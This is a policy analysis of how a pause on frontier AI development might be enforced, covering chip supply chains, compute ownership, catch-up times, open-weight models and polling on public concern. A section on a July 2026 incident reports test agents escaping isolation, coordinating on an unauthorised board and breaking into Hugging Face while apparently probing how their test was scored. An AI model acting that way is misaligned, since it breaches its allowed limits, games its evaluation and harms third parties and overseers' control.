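Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuit patterns on silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to manufacture almost every leading AI chip (Stanford HAI, 2026). Nvidia designs chips but leaves the manufacturing to others, and its chips provide over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute. Chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres provide much of the rest.

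Blocking the supply chain would have a large effect quite quickly. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At that rate, stopping production would leave the world with a third of the compute it would otherwise have after one year, and a ninth after two. But the owners of chips already sold could still train models on them.

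China is building a second supply chain, with Huawei as its main chip designer. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. The shortage should ease as Chinese memory production grows towards 2030.

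Scher and colleagues warn that the longer an agreement is delayed, the more likely supply chain bottlenecks are to loosen. Using the bottlenecks also gives China a reason to replace them, so a government whose fallback relies on them probably has more leverage now than it will in 2030.

### Is ownership becoming more concentrated?

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 63 per cent of the world's AI compute in the first quarter of 2024 and 71 per cent in the last quarter of 2025. The data omit some owners, and the estimates compare chips by rated speed, which may differ from their speed in practice.

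Nvidia's sales have not become more concentrated in the same way. Its top four or five customers accounted for about half of its data centre revenue from 2024 to 2026, according to Epoch AI. The five companies' growing share is therefore probably due in large part to the chips that some of them design themselves.

The compute held outside the five companies has more than doubled since early 2024, even though its share of the total has fallen. It was 37 per cent of the total then, or less than the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s. By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, and 29 per cent of that, nearly 6 million, was outside the five companies. That is enough for three developers the size of OpenAI.

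Rising concentration of compute therefore helps a fallback that only has to restrain the largest projects. But the growing stock outside the five companies makes it harder to keep every actor below a fixed amount of compute.

Compute is also concentrated by country. Since 2022, 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Excluding smuggled chips, companies based in China own just over 5 per cent, a share that has fallen over time. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median would raise the Chinese share to between 8 and 10 per cent.

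Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which Epoch AI says American export controls generally permit. These chips would be easier to cut off than smuggled ones, because the owner could end the contract.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, calls the US lead in building data centres fragile. Electricity supply, permits and political opposition are making it harder to build in the US, while Gulf states offer energy and money to developers who build there. If American companies moved more construction abroad, the number of owners would stay the same, but more governments would have large data centres on their territory and could seize them or refuse to admit inspectors.

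### The largest data centres and their cost

In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put these three sites at the top:

- New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic: about 1,037 megawatts
- Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI: about 946 megawatts
- Stargate Abilene, which OpenAI uses: about 824 megawatts

Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028, nearly three times the roughly 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego uses on average. The order of the top three sites is uncertain, since about one estimate in five is wrong by a factor of more than 1.4. Another list from Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 first, at 1,246 megawatts.

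Inspectors could cover a lot of compute by visiting relatively few places. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that 86 sites held 44 per cent of the world's AI compute in September 2026. But the largest individual sites do not seem to be increasing their share of the total. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, growing about 3.3-fold a year. Stanford HAI gives the same growth rate for the world's total since 2022.

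Few companies can afford to build at this scale. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $413 billion on capital investments in 2025, 84 per cent more than the year before, and Quartz (2026) reports projections of $600 billion to $700 billion for 2026. Arnold (2026), an analyst at BloombergNEF, expects the world's 14 largest publicly owned data centre operators to invest close to $750 billion in 2026, up from just under $450 billion in 2025.

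Epoch AI calculated in June that the five largest owners of compute were on course to be investing more than their businesses brought in by the third quarter of 2026. They have to cover the difference with savings or money from outside investors. If investors lost confidence, construction would slow without any government order. But while the money keeps coming, more and more lenders and shareholders stand to lose from a pause.

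### The developers and the owners are mostly different companies

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. The following estimates of compute use in December 2025 come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and the ownership information is mostly from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

| Developer | Compute used (H100 equivalents) | Main owners of the chips |
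|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | SpaceXAI |

These five developers used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents, probably less than half of those running worldwide. The rest ran smaller developers' models, cloud services, and the systems that choose advertisements and social media posts, among other things.

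This separation lets a government act against either the developers or their cloud providers. If OpenAI or Anthropic defied an order to stop training, the government could order their cloud providers to cut them off. But an order that applied only to the five developers would leave more than half of the world's AI compute available to anyone else who could pay for it. For example, researchers could leave a paused company and rent chips under a new name. To prevent this, cloud companies would have to check who their customers were and what those customers were doing.

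Some compute owners would also have a conflict of interest. Google rents chips to Anthropic and competes with it through Google DeepMind, so a government that asked Google to police its customers would give it power over a rival.

The leading developers may come to use a much larger share of the world's compute. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in both 2024 and 2025, faster than the world's total grew. Epoch AI gives a simple illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total each year. They would have 40 per cent after about two and a half years and around 80 per cent after five. An order to a few developers would then cover much more of the world's compute than it would now. But total investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so the leading developers may not be able to keep growing this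 fast.

### How quickly could a smaller actor catch up?

Controlling the largest owners is useful only for as long as smaller ones stay behind. The catch-up times that Carlsmith gives for a rogue actor facing a paused leader follow from a short calculation. Suppose the rogue has a fraction s of the leader's compute, and better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of k each year. The rogue catches up after

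t = ln(1/s) / ln(k) years.

If the compute needed halves every eight months, k is about 2.8. An actor with 10 per cent of the leader's compute needs a tenfold fall, which takes 3.3 halvings, or 2.2 years. An actor with 1 per cent needs twice as long.

At the ends of Ho and colleagues' confidence interval, the actor with 10 per cent would catch up in anything from 1.4 to 3.9 years. Newer estimates put the yearly fall in the compute needed at 6, 16 or even 60 times, which would shorten the wait considerably:

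| Yearly fall in compute needed | Catch-up time with 10% of the leader's compute | Catch-up time with 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times (halving every 8 months) | 27 months | 53 months |
| 6 times | 15 months | 31 months |
| 16 times | 10 months | 20 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 13 months |

The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues measured how well language models predict text, while the newer estimates use benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as coding and mathematics. Benchmark scores also improve when developers use better training data, teach a model to reason step by step, or train it on the answers of a stronger model. These are real ways of catching up, so the higher estimates may be more relevant to a pause. But developers can also train specifically for the tests, which makes a cheaper model's scores overstate how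 close it is to the leader's ability.

Matching a level that somebody has already reached is also easier than going beyond it, because a follower knows that the goal is possible and can often study the leader's product. The rogue would lose this advantage once it caught up with the leader. If a dangerous system needed ten times the paused leader's compute with today's algorithms, an actor with 10 per cent of the leader's compute would have to wait for the requirement to fall a hundredfold. Even at the same rate of progress, this would take 4.4 years, instead of 2.2 years for a tenfold fall.

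A pause might also slow algorithmic progress by leaving less compute for experiments. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used most of its research compute in 2024 for research and experiments, and less for final training runs. If the pause stopped these experiments at the largest companies, others would have fewer discoveries to copy and no new frontier models to learn from. If progress were half as fast, with each halving taking 16 months instead of eight, all the catch-up times would double. But Carlsmith notes that AI systems that do research could speed up algorithmic progress.

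The formula also assumes that the rogue's training run can last no longer than the leader's. But an actor with a tenth of the chips can do the same amount of computing by running them ten times as long. If the leader's run took three months and algorithms improved at Ho and colleagues' rate, the rogue would finish soonest, after 23 months, by waiting 11 months for better algorithms and then training for about a year. If it waited until it could complete the run in three months, it would finish after about 30 months.

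The comparison also depends on which projects one chooses. China has about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States, a gap that would take 23 months to make up at Ho and colleagues' rate of algorithmic progress. But by Epoch AI's estimates, China has around 2 million H100 equivalents in total, including smuggled chips, which is slightly more than OpenAI used in December 2025. If the Chinese government pooled these chips, it could have a project as large as OpenAI's without waiting for better algorithms. Combining them would be difficult, because they are of different types and in many places. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

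If the United States and China both paused but didn't restrain anyone else, Scher and colleagues think the next closest actor would probably take a couple of years to catch up. Carlsmith is more hopeful about a large coalition of countries that controls compute. He thinks it could be reasonably confident that nobody would build a potentially world-ending system for at least a few years, especially if it tightened its limits as algorithms improved.

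The limits might have to tighten very quickly. At Ho and colleagues' rate, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about six after a year to stay equally strict. At a rate of 16 times a year, it would have to fall to one. Even a very concentrated chip industry would then provide only a short delay, because nobody could monitor every computer with a single advanced chip.

### Spreading out the training

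Developers normally train a model on chips that are close together because the chips must constantly exchange results. Engineers can make these exchanges less frequent by letting each site train its own copy of the model for a while before combining the copies. The sites can then use slower connections, but the model may learn less from the same amount of computing.

A project that needed 100,000 H100s could in principle spread them across 100 sites with 1,000 chips each. Each site would draw about one megawatt, far less than the 10 megawatts at which satellites reliably detect data centres. Distributed training therefore makes detection less able to rely on large, visible sites.

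Spreading a training run across sites weakens control over chip owners and suppliers much less than it weakens control over individual data centers. Someone still has to buy or rent 100,000 chips, and sales records would show where many of them had gone. When a hyperscaler spreads a run over several of its own campuses, there is still only one company to regulate. A project that combines chips from many small owners is harder to control, because none of them has enough chips to attract attention.

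### Running models instead of training them

An order that limited only training would miss a growing part of AI development. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve customers. Using more compute to run a finished model can also make it more capable, for instance through longer reasoning on each problem or many copies working together.

Chips' ability to run models is improving faster than their overall speed. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A pause on training that let companies run as many agents as they liked could therefore still lead to rapid changes in what AI did, including how much research it carried out.

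Controlling chip owners is more useful here than limiting the size of training runs, because a company needs a lot of chips to run millions of copies of a model. But someone who steals a finished model can skip training and run a few copies on far less hardware, so a single theft could bring them level with the leader overnight. IFP wants the US government to help set security standards that protect models from theft, which would also help keep a pause effective.

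### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make it work, so anyone with enough hardware can download and run it. The best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

If only the leading closed developers paused, the four-month lag between closed and open-weight models suggests that the public could soon download a model as good as the paused ones, and nobody could recall it. So the pause would also have to include the companies that make open-weight models, including Chinese companies such as DeepSeek.

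The lag might grow during a pause if open-weight developers learn partly from the closed models. They can do this by training on a closed model's answers, a practice called distillation, which IFP recommends that the government help companies prevent. Distillation could continue if a paused company kept selling access to its best model. But once open-weight developers had caught up, they would have nothing better to copy, and further progress would depend much more on their own research and compute.

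The gap has widened slightly while the leading closed developers have been adding compute quickly, which is weak evidence that concentration is having an effect. But other developers have stayed close behind despite the concentrated ownership, and their four-month lag is shorter than any catch-up time in the table.

### Easy to find but hard to regulate

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle are also among the richest companies in the world, and they can afford lobbying and long court cases. They know more about their own systems than any regulator does, and governments depend on their cloud services. Epoch AI found that investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4 per cent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share. Suddenly stopping this investment could harm the whole economy, so the companies' size could make politicians less willing to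 use a power that is technically easy to use.

Carlsmith replies that governments already regulate powerful industries, including aviation, banking and nuclear power. He thinks a company that might kill everyone should have to make a safety case at least as detailed as a nuclear operator's, and that proceeding without a neutral third party's approval should be illegal. A large AI company may also simply obey, as Anthropic quickly did after the June export control directive, although Anthropic could reasonably hope to get its models back on the market soon.

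Chip owners might also have less reason to resist than developers do. If OpenAI stopped research and training, about half of its chips would be free for other work. Other customers would probably rent them, since Epoch AI finds that demand for running AI models appears to be growing much faster than supply. The price of renting AI chips rose by around 30 per cent in the first months of 2026. A cloud company could therefore lose a training customer and still rent out the same chips, at least for a while.

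This makes a limit on training easier to accept than a limit on data centres or chip production. But the five owners are investing hundreds of billions of dollars because they expect AI to keep improving. If a pause ended that expectation, they could lose a lot of money even with every chip in use. They would probably tolerate a pause of a few months much more readily than one with no end date.

### The danger of relying on powerful companies

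A fallback that works because a few companies own the chips might make those companies more powerful. If the government relied on cloud providers to enforce a pause, those providers would decide which customers could have compute and which looked suspicious. A small developer that they wrongly cut off might go bankrupt before it could prove its innocence. The government might also become reluctant to break up large companies or help new ones enter the market, because the existing five companies would be easier to supervise.

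A pause could also lock in the leading developers' advantage. IFP warns that when AI speeds up research inside a leading company, the models it uses internally could become much more capable than those available to the public. This would give the company great economic power, or an advantage in areas such as cyber operations and persuasion. A pause that banned new training but let companies keep using unreleased models would preserve this gap.

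Carlsmith is less worried about domestic regulation than about international control. A national regulator can approve or forbid AI systems without building any, just as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies planes without making them. Companies could show it confidential evidence that their systems were safe and continue to compete. But Chinese and American developers would find it much harder to trust an international regulator with their secrets, since some of its staff might pass them to the other side. One solution is to combine everyone's work in a single project, but that would put a dangerous amount of power in one place.

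The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would not merge AI projects, but it would give the two most powerful countries, the United States and China, a great deal of control over everyone else's computing. These two would be the first members of the executive council that governed the treaty, although other countries could join later. Scher and colleagues argue that limiting the number of countries needed to change the treaty makes it more flexible.

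Carlsmith points out that AI development concentrates power even without a pause. A company or country that races ahead could gain far more power than a regulator gets from controlling chips, and slowing down would give people time to strengthen checks and balances. He suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring transparency, and setting expiry dates for emergency powers. He is especially concerned about plans in which one country or coalition uses AI-powered military dominance to impose restraint.

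Some of these risks seem manageable for a domestic pause. A public regulator could decide which projects have to stop, and the cloud companies would only carry out its orders. Customers could appeal to a court, and the regulator could apply the same rules to the cloud companies' own AI labs as to labs that rent from them.

A regulator that can supervise five companies could probably supervise twenty, as long as they had to report large purchases of chips and who was using them. Governments could therefore keep this fallback without protecting the five largest owners of compute from competition. Supervising thousands of small owners would be much harder, and better algorithms could make that necessary even if the biggest companies kept growing.

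## Public concern and political will

A regulator can supervise chip owners, whether there are five or twenty, only if politicians give it the power. Some people who favour waiting expect politicians to become more willing to do so, because AI will affect more lives and cause more accidents until voters insist on action. This will happen only if public concern rises and changes what people with authority do.

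### Is concern rising?

The best evidence comes from pollsters who repeat the same question, since a small change in wording can move the answers by many points. Pew Research Center (2026) asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, 38 per cent were more concerned than excited. By August 2023, 52 per cent were. This measure of general concern has hardly moved since, while AI has become far more capable. It was 52 per cent again in June 2026, in a survey of 3,488 adults with a margin of error of 1.8 points.

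Answers to other questions have changed more. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who believe AI does more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then rose to 39 per cent in 2026. The rise since 2025 is sharp, but it only returns the share to about its 2023 level. Among adults under 30, however, the share rose substantially between 2023 and 2026. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, which covers a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, also reports growing worry.

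Fear of job loss has risen more steadily. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share of workers who worry technology could make their jobs obsolete rose seven percentage points in one year.

| Question, with the same wording each time | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center) | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
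| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |
| The same, ages 18 to 29 (Gallup) | 30% | 27% | 36% | 47% |
| Extremely or very worried about AI (Fox News) | 56% | – | 63% | – |
| AI will mean fewer jobs over 20 years (Pew Research Center) | – | 64% | – | 71% |
| Technology could make my job obsolete (Saad) | – | – | 20% | 27% |

Pew's latest figures date from the month before AI agents attacked Hugging Face, so they can't show whether the incident changed anyone's mind.

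### Slower, but not stopped

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In an AP-NORC Center (2026) poll of 2,140 adults, conducted between 24 and 28 September 2026 with a margin of error of 2.9 points, 64 per cent said "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

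This view was already common before the July attack. In a May poll by the Economist and YouGov, 71 per cent of Americans said AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) also found that majorities thought so. The AP-NORC figure is lower than the May figure, but they come from different pollsters, so the gap is not evidence that support for slowing down has fallen.

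Very few people want to stop AI completely. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a September poll of 2,051 adults in which most were worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. But most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. When voters in a Fox poll had to choose between a careful approach that managed the risks and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, however, eight in ten chose the careful approach.

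A pause by the United States alone would force people to choose between slowing AI development and keeping up with China, a choice they would rather avoid. A verified agreement with China would suit them better, since both countries would slow down and neither would have to fall behind. Research by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) found majorities in favour of government regulation, independent testing and international cooperation, along with support for American progress in AI. Public opinion therefore seems to favour a verified agreement, the most ambitious fallback, over a national pause, even though an agreement is much harder to arrange.

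### How highly voters rank it

People can worry about an issue and still vote on other grounds. In October, 44 per cent of registered voters told Pew Research Center that AI was very important to their vote in the November midterm elections, compared with 84 per cent for the economy. AI ranked 11th out of 16 issues, just behind gun policy and abortion (*Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, 2026).

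AI does much worse as an issue when pollsters don't offer a list. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July survey that asked 2,779 registered voters to name the one issue they most wanted candidates to discuss. Fewer than 4 per cent named AI.

Gallup (2026) asks people every month to name the country's most important problem. In July, fewer than 0.5 per cent of 1,200 adults mentioned the advance of computers or technology. The figure was 1 per cent in each of the next two readings, the same as in April, so there is no sign of a jump after the attack. Some people who worry about AI taking jobs may have been counted under unemployment instead, but that category stood at only 1 per cent in July.

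Some evidence, however, suggests that AI ranks high among public concerns. A September poll by Emerson ranked AI regulation just after immigration and gasoline prices, according to UA.News' *War with Iran ranks among key US midterm issues*. In April 2026, Chapman University's annual survey of American fears found two AI worries in the top ten. Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reports that 51.9 per cent of 1,221 adults were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm politics, which ranked third. But the Chapman researchers had not asked about AI in this way before, so their results don't show that fear of it had grown.

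These polls can all be right, because many people consider AI important when someone mentions it but few bring it up themselves. Politicians pay attention to the difference. In April, only 6 per cent of the senior congressional staff surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) expected AI and data centres to be among voters' top three issues, while 93 per cent named the cost of living.

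### Other countries

Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighs concern across 37 countries, although worry is high in Western countries. In spring 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI. Half of people in both the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited, compared with only 16 per cent in South Korea.

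Chinese respondents have been among the most positive about AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, which Stanford HAI included in its 2025 AI Index, 83 per cent of respondents in China thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. Ipsos reached mostly urban, educated people online in China, so the true gap may be smaller.

The Chinese government doesn't face competitive elections, so a joint pause depends less on public opinion there than in the United States. Still, if most Chinese people are enthusiastic about AI, officials will feel little public pressure to slow it. Their willingness to pause would have to come from their own view of the danger or from what the United States offered in return. Growing worry among American voters would affect that willingness only indirectly.

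### From worry to a decision

Public worry about AI can lead to a pause in AI development only if several other conditions are met. People have to pay attention to the problem long enough to influence policy, and organised groups have to keep pressing after news coverage fades. Somebody also needs a proposal that is ready to become law, and an official with the authority to adopt it has to be willing to do so.

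Suppose, for illustration, that each of these four steps has a 50 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all four happening is then about 6 per cent. Raising the chance of public attention to 90 per cent would increase the overall chance only to about 11 per cent. If public attention stayed at 50 per cent but each of the other three steps rose to 90 per cent, the overall chance would be about 36 per cent. An advocate who waits for opinion to shift may therefore gain much less than one who works on organisation and drafting in the meantime.

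The political scientist John Kingdon (1984) described how these steps come together in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He thought of problems, proposals and politics as three largely separate streams. Officials notice a problem because of a disaster or a striking statistic. Specialists work on proposals for years, often with no particular crisis in mind. Elections and changes of national mood alter what politicians will accept. A policy window opens when the streams meet, and it usually closes soon afterwards.

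On Kingdon's account, waiting for a window is reasonable only for people who are ready to use it. If, for example, windows opened at random, once every two years on average, and stayed open for six months, a group with a finished bill would have a 78 per cent chance of at least one opportunity within three years. A group that needed a year to write its bill after a window opened would miss every one.

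The economist Anthony Downs was more pessimistic about how long the public stays interested. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), he described an "issue-attention cycle". A problem exists for some time before most people notice it. Then a dramatic event causes alarm, along with confidence that society can solve the problem. People gradually realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to pay, and many become discouraged, bored or afraid to think about the problem. Interest falls, and attention moves to another issue.

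If public concern about AI follows this cycle, political will is strongest soon after an alarming event, and a government that waits a year to act will find less of it. However, Downs noticed that agencies and programmes created at the peak often outlast the public's interest. That is a reason to set up something lasting soon after such an event, such as an inspectorate or a conditional pause, even if the government isn't ready to halt development.

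AI may hold people's attention for longer than the issues Downs had in mind. He expected the cycle when most people do not suffer from a problem themselves, and when the arrangements behind it benefit a majority or a powerful minority. AI fits this description quite well now. In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 57 per cent of Americans said AI was bad for society, but 50 per cent said it was good for them personally, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. If the 71 per cent who expect fewer jobs are right, AI will directly harm far more people, and they are unlikely to lose interest in it.

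### The attack on Hugging Face and what followed

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents that were being tested on their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried it out. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

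OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. In September, Reuters reported that the company was pushing for mandatory national safety rules, and Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation into the breach. Amodei published his call to pace the frontier on 12 September.

President Trump did not want to slow AI development, arguing that doing so would give China an advantage. He has also called warnings about AI a "hoax", as The Pulse of NH notes. But on 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The US–China dialogue and incident channel, announced four days earlier, did not limit AI development. VOA has since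 reported an agreement on human control of military superintelligence, which would not limit development either.

States have been more willing to legislate than the federal government. Illinois has SB 315, and New York's RAISE Act, which sets safety duties for developers of the most capable models, takes effect on 1 January 2027. States can regulate companies that do business within their borders, but they cannot negotiate a pause in AI development with China.

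Kingdon's theory fits these events fairly well. The attack gave officials a specific problem, with an identifiable victim and an independent investigation. Proposals for auditors and internal controls were already circulating. The President was willing to accept these if they were voluntary, and he signed an accord 75 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. He would not accept a limit on development, so the policy window did not help proposals for a pause. Representative Ansari's proposal that Congress pause advanced AI before 2027 faces the same obstacle, and would need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto.

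The theory's weakness is that it is easier to apply afterwards than beforehand. If a proposal fails, someone can always say that the streams had not met. Advocates waiting for a window should decide in advance what would count as one, such as an incident of a certain severity or a committee chair's promise to hold a vote. Otherwise, no missed opportunity will count as evidence that waiting was a mistake.

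Downs's cycle fits less well, because general concern has stayed high since it jumped in 2023. He was writing about attention, though, which can fade while people remain concerned. By Gallup's measure, the attack caused no wave of public alarm that could subside. Yet companies and officials were far more active in the autumn than in the spring, and Anthropic's delay came more than four months after the attack. Much of the response seems to have come from people who work on AI or govern it, including the employees who signed an open letter, without much change in what voters named as the country's main problem.

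If so, a government might become willing to pause before the public demands it, or stay unwilling for years while large majorities tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast.

### Promises from the companies

A company's willingness to pause can change faster than a government's, and Anthropic's decreased and then increased in 2026. In February, a new version of its policy dropped its pledge to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Later in the year, the company said it would slow down or pause if other developers verifiably did the same.

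The old pledge depended only on Anthropic's own safeguards, so it could take effect while every competitor carried on. The new one applies only if competitors slow down too and someone can verify that they have. Better verification would therefore make the new pledge more useful over time, whereas the old one became harder to keep as competition increased. But the new pledge is also easier to make, because it depends on rivals who may never act.

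A simple example shows how much can depend on one company. Suppose there are five developers. One will slow down whatever happens, another will do so if at least one competitor has, a third if two have, and so on. All five end up slowing down. If the company that would have gone first decides to wait for one other, none of them moves, even though four of the five have exactly the same attitude as before. (The example also assumes that each company can see what the others are doing.)

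Anthropic's decision on 30 November to postpone pretraining is more important than the length of the delay suggests, because the company acted without waiting for others. The other companies have been less clear. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed in September that the industry needed "to pace the frontier" and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Elon Musk posted that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. None of these statements commits a company to stop at a particular level of danger.

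### What pushes the other way

As AI companies' revenue grows, keeping a promise to pause costs them more. Reuters reported in August, citing a source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. The Business Times put OpenAI's at more than $40 billion that month and reported that the company was preparing to go public. A listing would force a company to tell investors about its risks, which might help regulators. It would also give many more people, including ordinary savers, a financial reason to oppose a pause, and managers would see the effect of any delay in the share price the same day.

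The industry also spends money on elections. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. It opposes state laws it considers a burden on AI companies. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Such spending probably has the most effect on issues that few voters care strongly about, because politicians can follow donors on those issues without losing many votes. If AI rose from 11th place to third, lobbying against popular limits would become harder.

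Dependence on AI could also weaken support for a pause. Pew Research Center found that about half of American adults use chatbots and roughly one in four use them every day. So far, people have become both more dependent on AI and more critical of it. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that use had grown, as had the number of people who thought AI did more harm than good in their daily lives. In the Chapman survey, 46 per cent of weekly users feared AI's effect on politics, compared with 55 per cent of people who never used it, though this may be because people who fear AI avoid it.

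Dependence on AI matters more for some fallbacks than for others. An order to switch off existing models would hurt customers immediately, as Anthropic's customers found in June when they lost access to Fable 5 under the export control directive. A halt to training would let them keep the tools they already had. Advocates of a pause could make it more acceptable by saying that nobody would lose the AI they already use.

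Republicans and Democrats are moving apart on AI. In June 2025, 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about it, according to *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). Before then, Republicans had been the more concerned party. By the autumn of 2026, about three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. Democrats were also 16 points more likely to see a high risk of human extinction and 20 points more likely to call AI very important to their vote. These questions differ from the one in 2025, so they don't measure how much the gap has grown, but the answers to all three suggest that Democrats are now more concerned.

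Polarisation could help a domestic law if the party more worried about AI won control of Congress and the White House. But it would make a treaty much harder to approve, because two-thirds of the senators present must vote for it. A President can sign some international agreements without the Senate, but a successor from the other party could withdraw, and China would know that.

Neither party has won over the public on AI yet. In July, Daniller and colleagues found that 51 per cent of Americans agreed with neither party on AI, by far the highest figure for any of the 12 policy areas they asked about. Two-thirds disapproved of Trump's handling of AI in the AP-NORC poll, but only about half of Democrats thought their own party was better equipped to deal with it. So a politician from either party could still make AI safety a popular cause, but neither party's victory would reliably bring a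 pause.

AI is getting good at changing people's minds. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI out-argued champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to donate real money. Campaigners for a pause can use the same tools, but AI companies have earlier access to the best models and more money to run them. Even if the two sides' efforts cancelled out, officials might stop trusting letters and calls from constituents once AI could produce them by the million, which would make it harder to tell when voters really cared.

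### Useful measures and blunt ones

Voters who want to act on their worries will find it much easier to block a data centre than to secure a treaty. The building is visible, local officials often make the decision, and nobody has to draft technical rules. In Pew's October survey, 61 per cent of voters disliked political leaders who supported data centres near them, and only 8 per cent liked them. Among Republicans, 44 per cent disliked such leaders and 14 per cent liked them, so the parties differ more in how strongly they feel than in which side they take.

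Opposition to data centres is also organised. Data Center Watch, a research project run by the security company 10a Labs, counted 142 activist groups in 24 states. It estimated that local opposition had blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2023 and March 2025. Campaigners for an AI pause have had far less success. But much of the opposition to data centres has little to do with AI safety. Residents worry about electricity prices, water and noise, and the ABC poll found that people were more opposed to data centres in their own communities than in the country as a whole.

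A local ban on new data centres is a crude way to slow dangerous AI. Developers can build in the next county or another country. The ban applies equally to data centres for training AI and those for storing hospital records, and it doesn't affect existing ones. Even a worldwide ban on new data centres would only partly slow AI development. By Epoch AI's and Ho and colleagues' estimates, new chips and better algorithms together bring about a ninefold gain each year, and better algorithms alone would bring a 2.8-fold gain. The actual gain under a ban would be higher, because owners could put faster chips into existing buildings.

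A ban would at least give researchers and legislators some extra time if it reduced total construction, but if it drove construction abroad, any later pause would have to include more governments.

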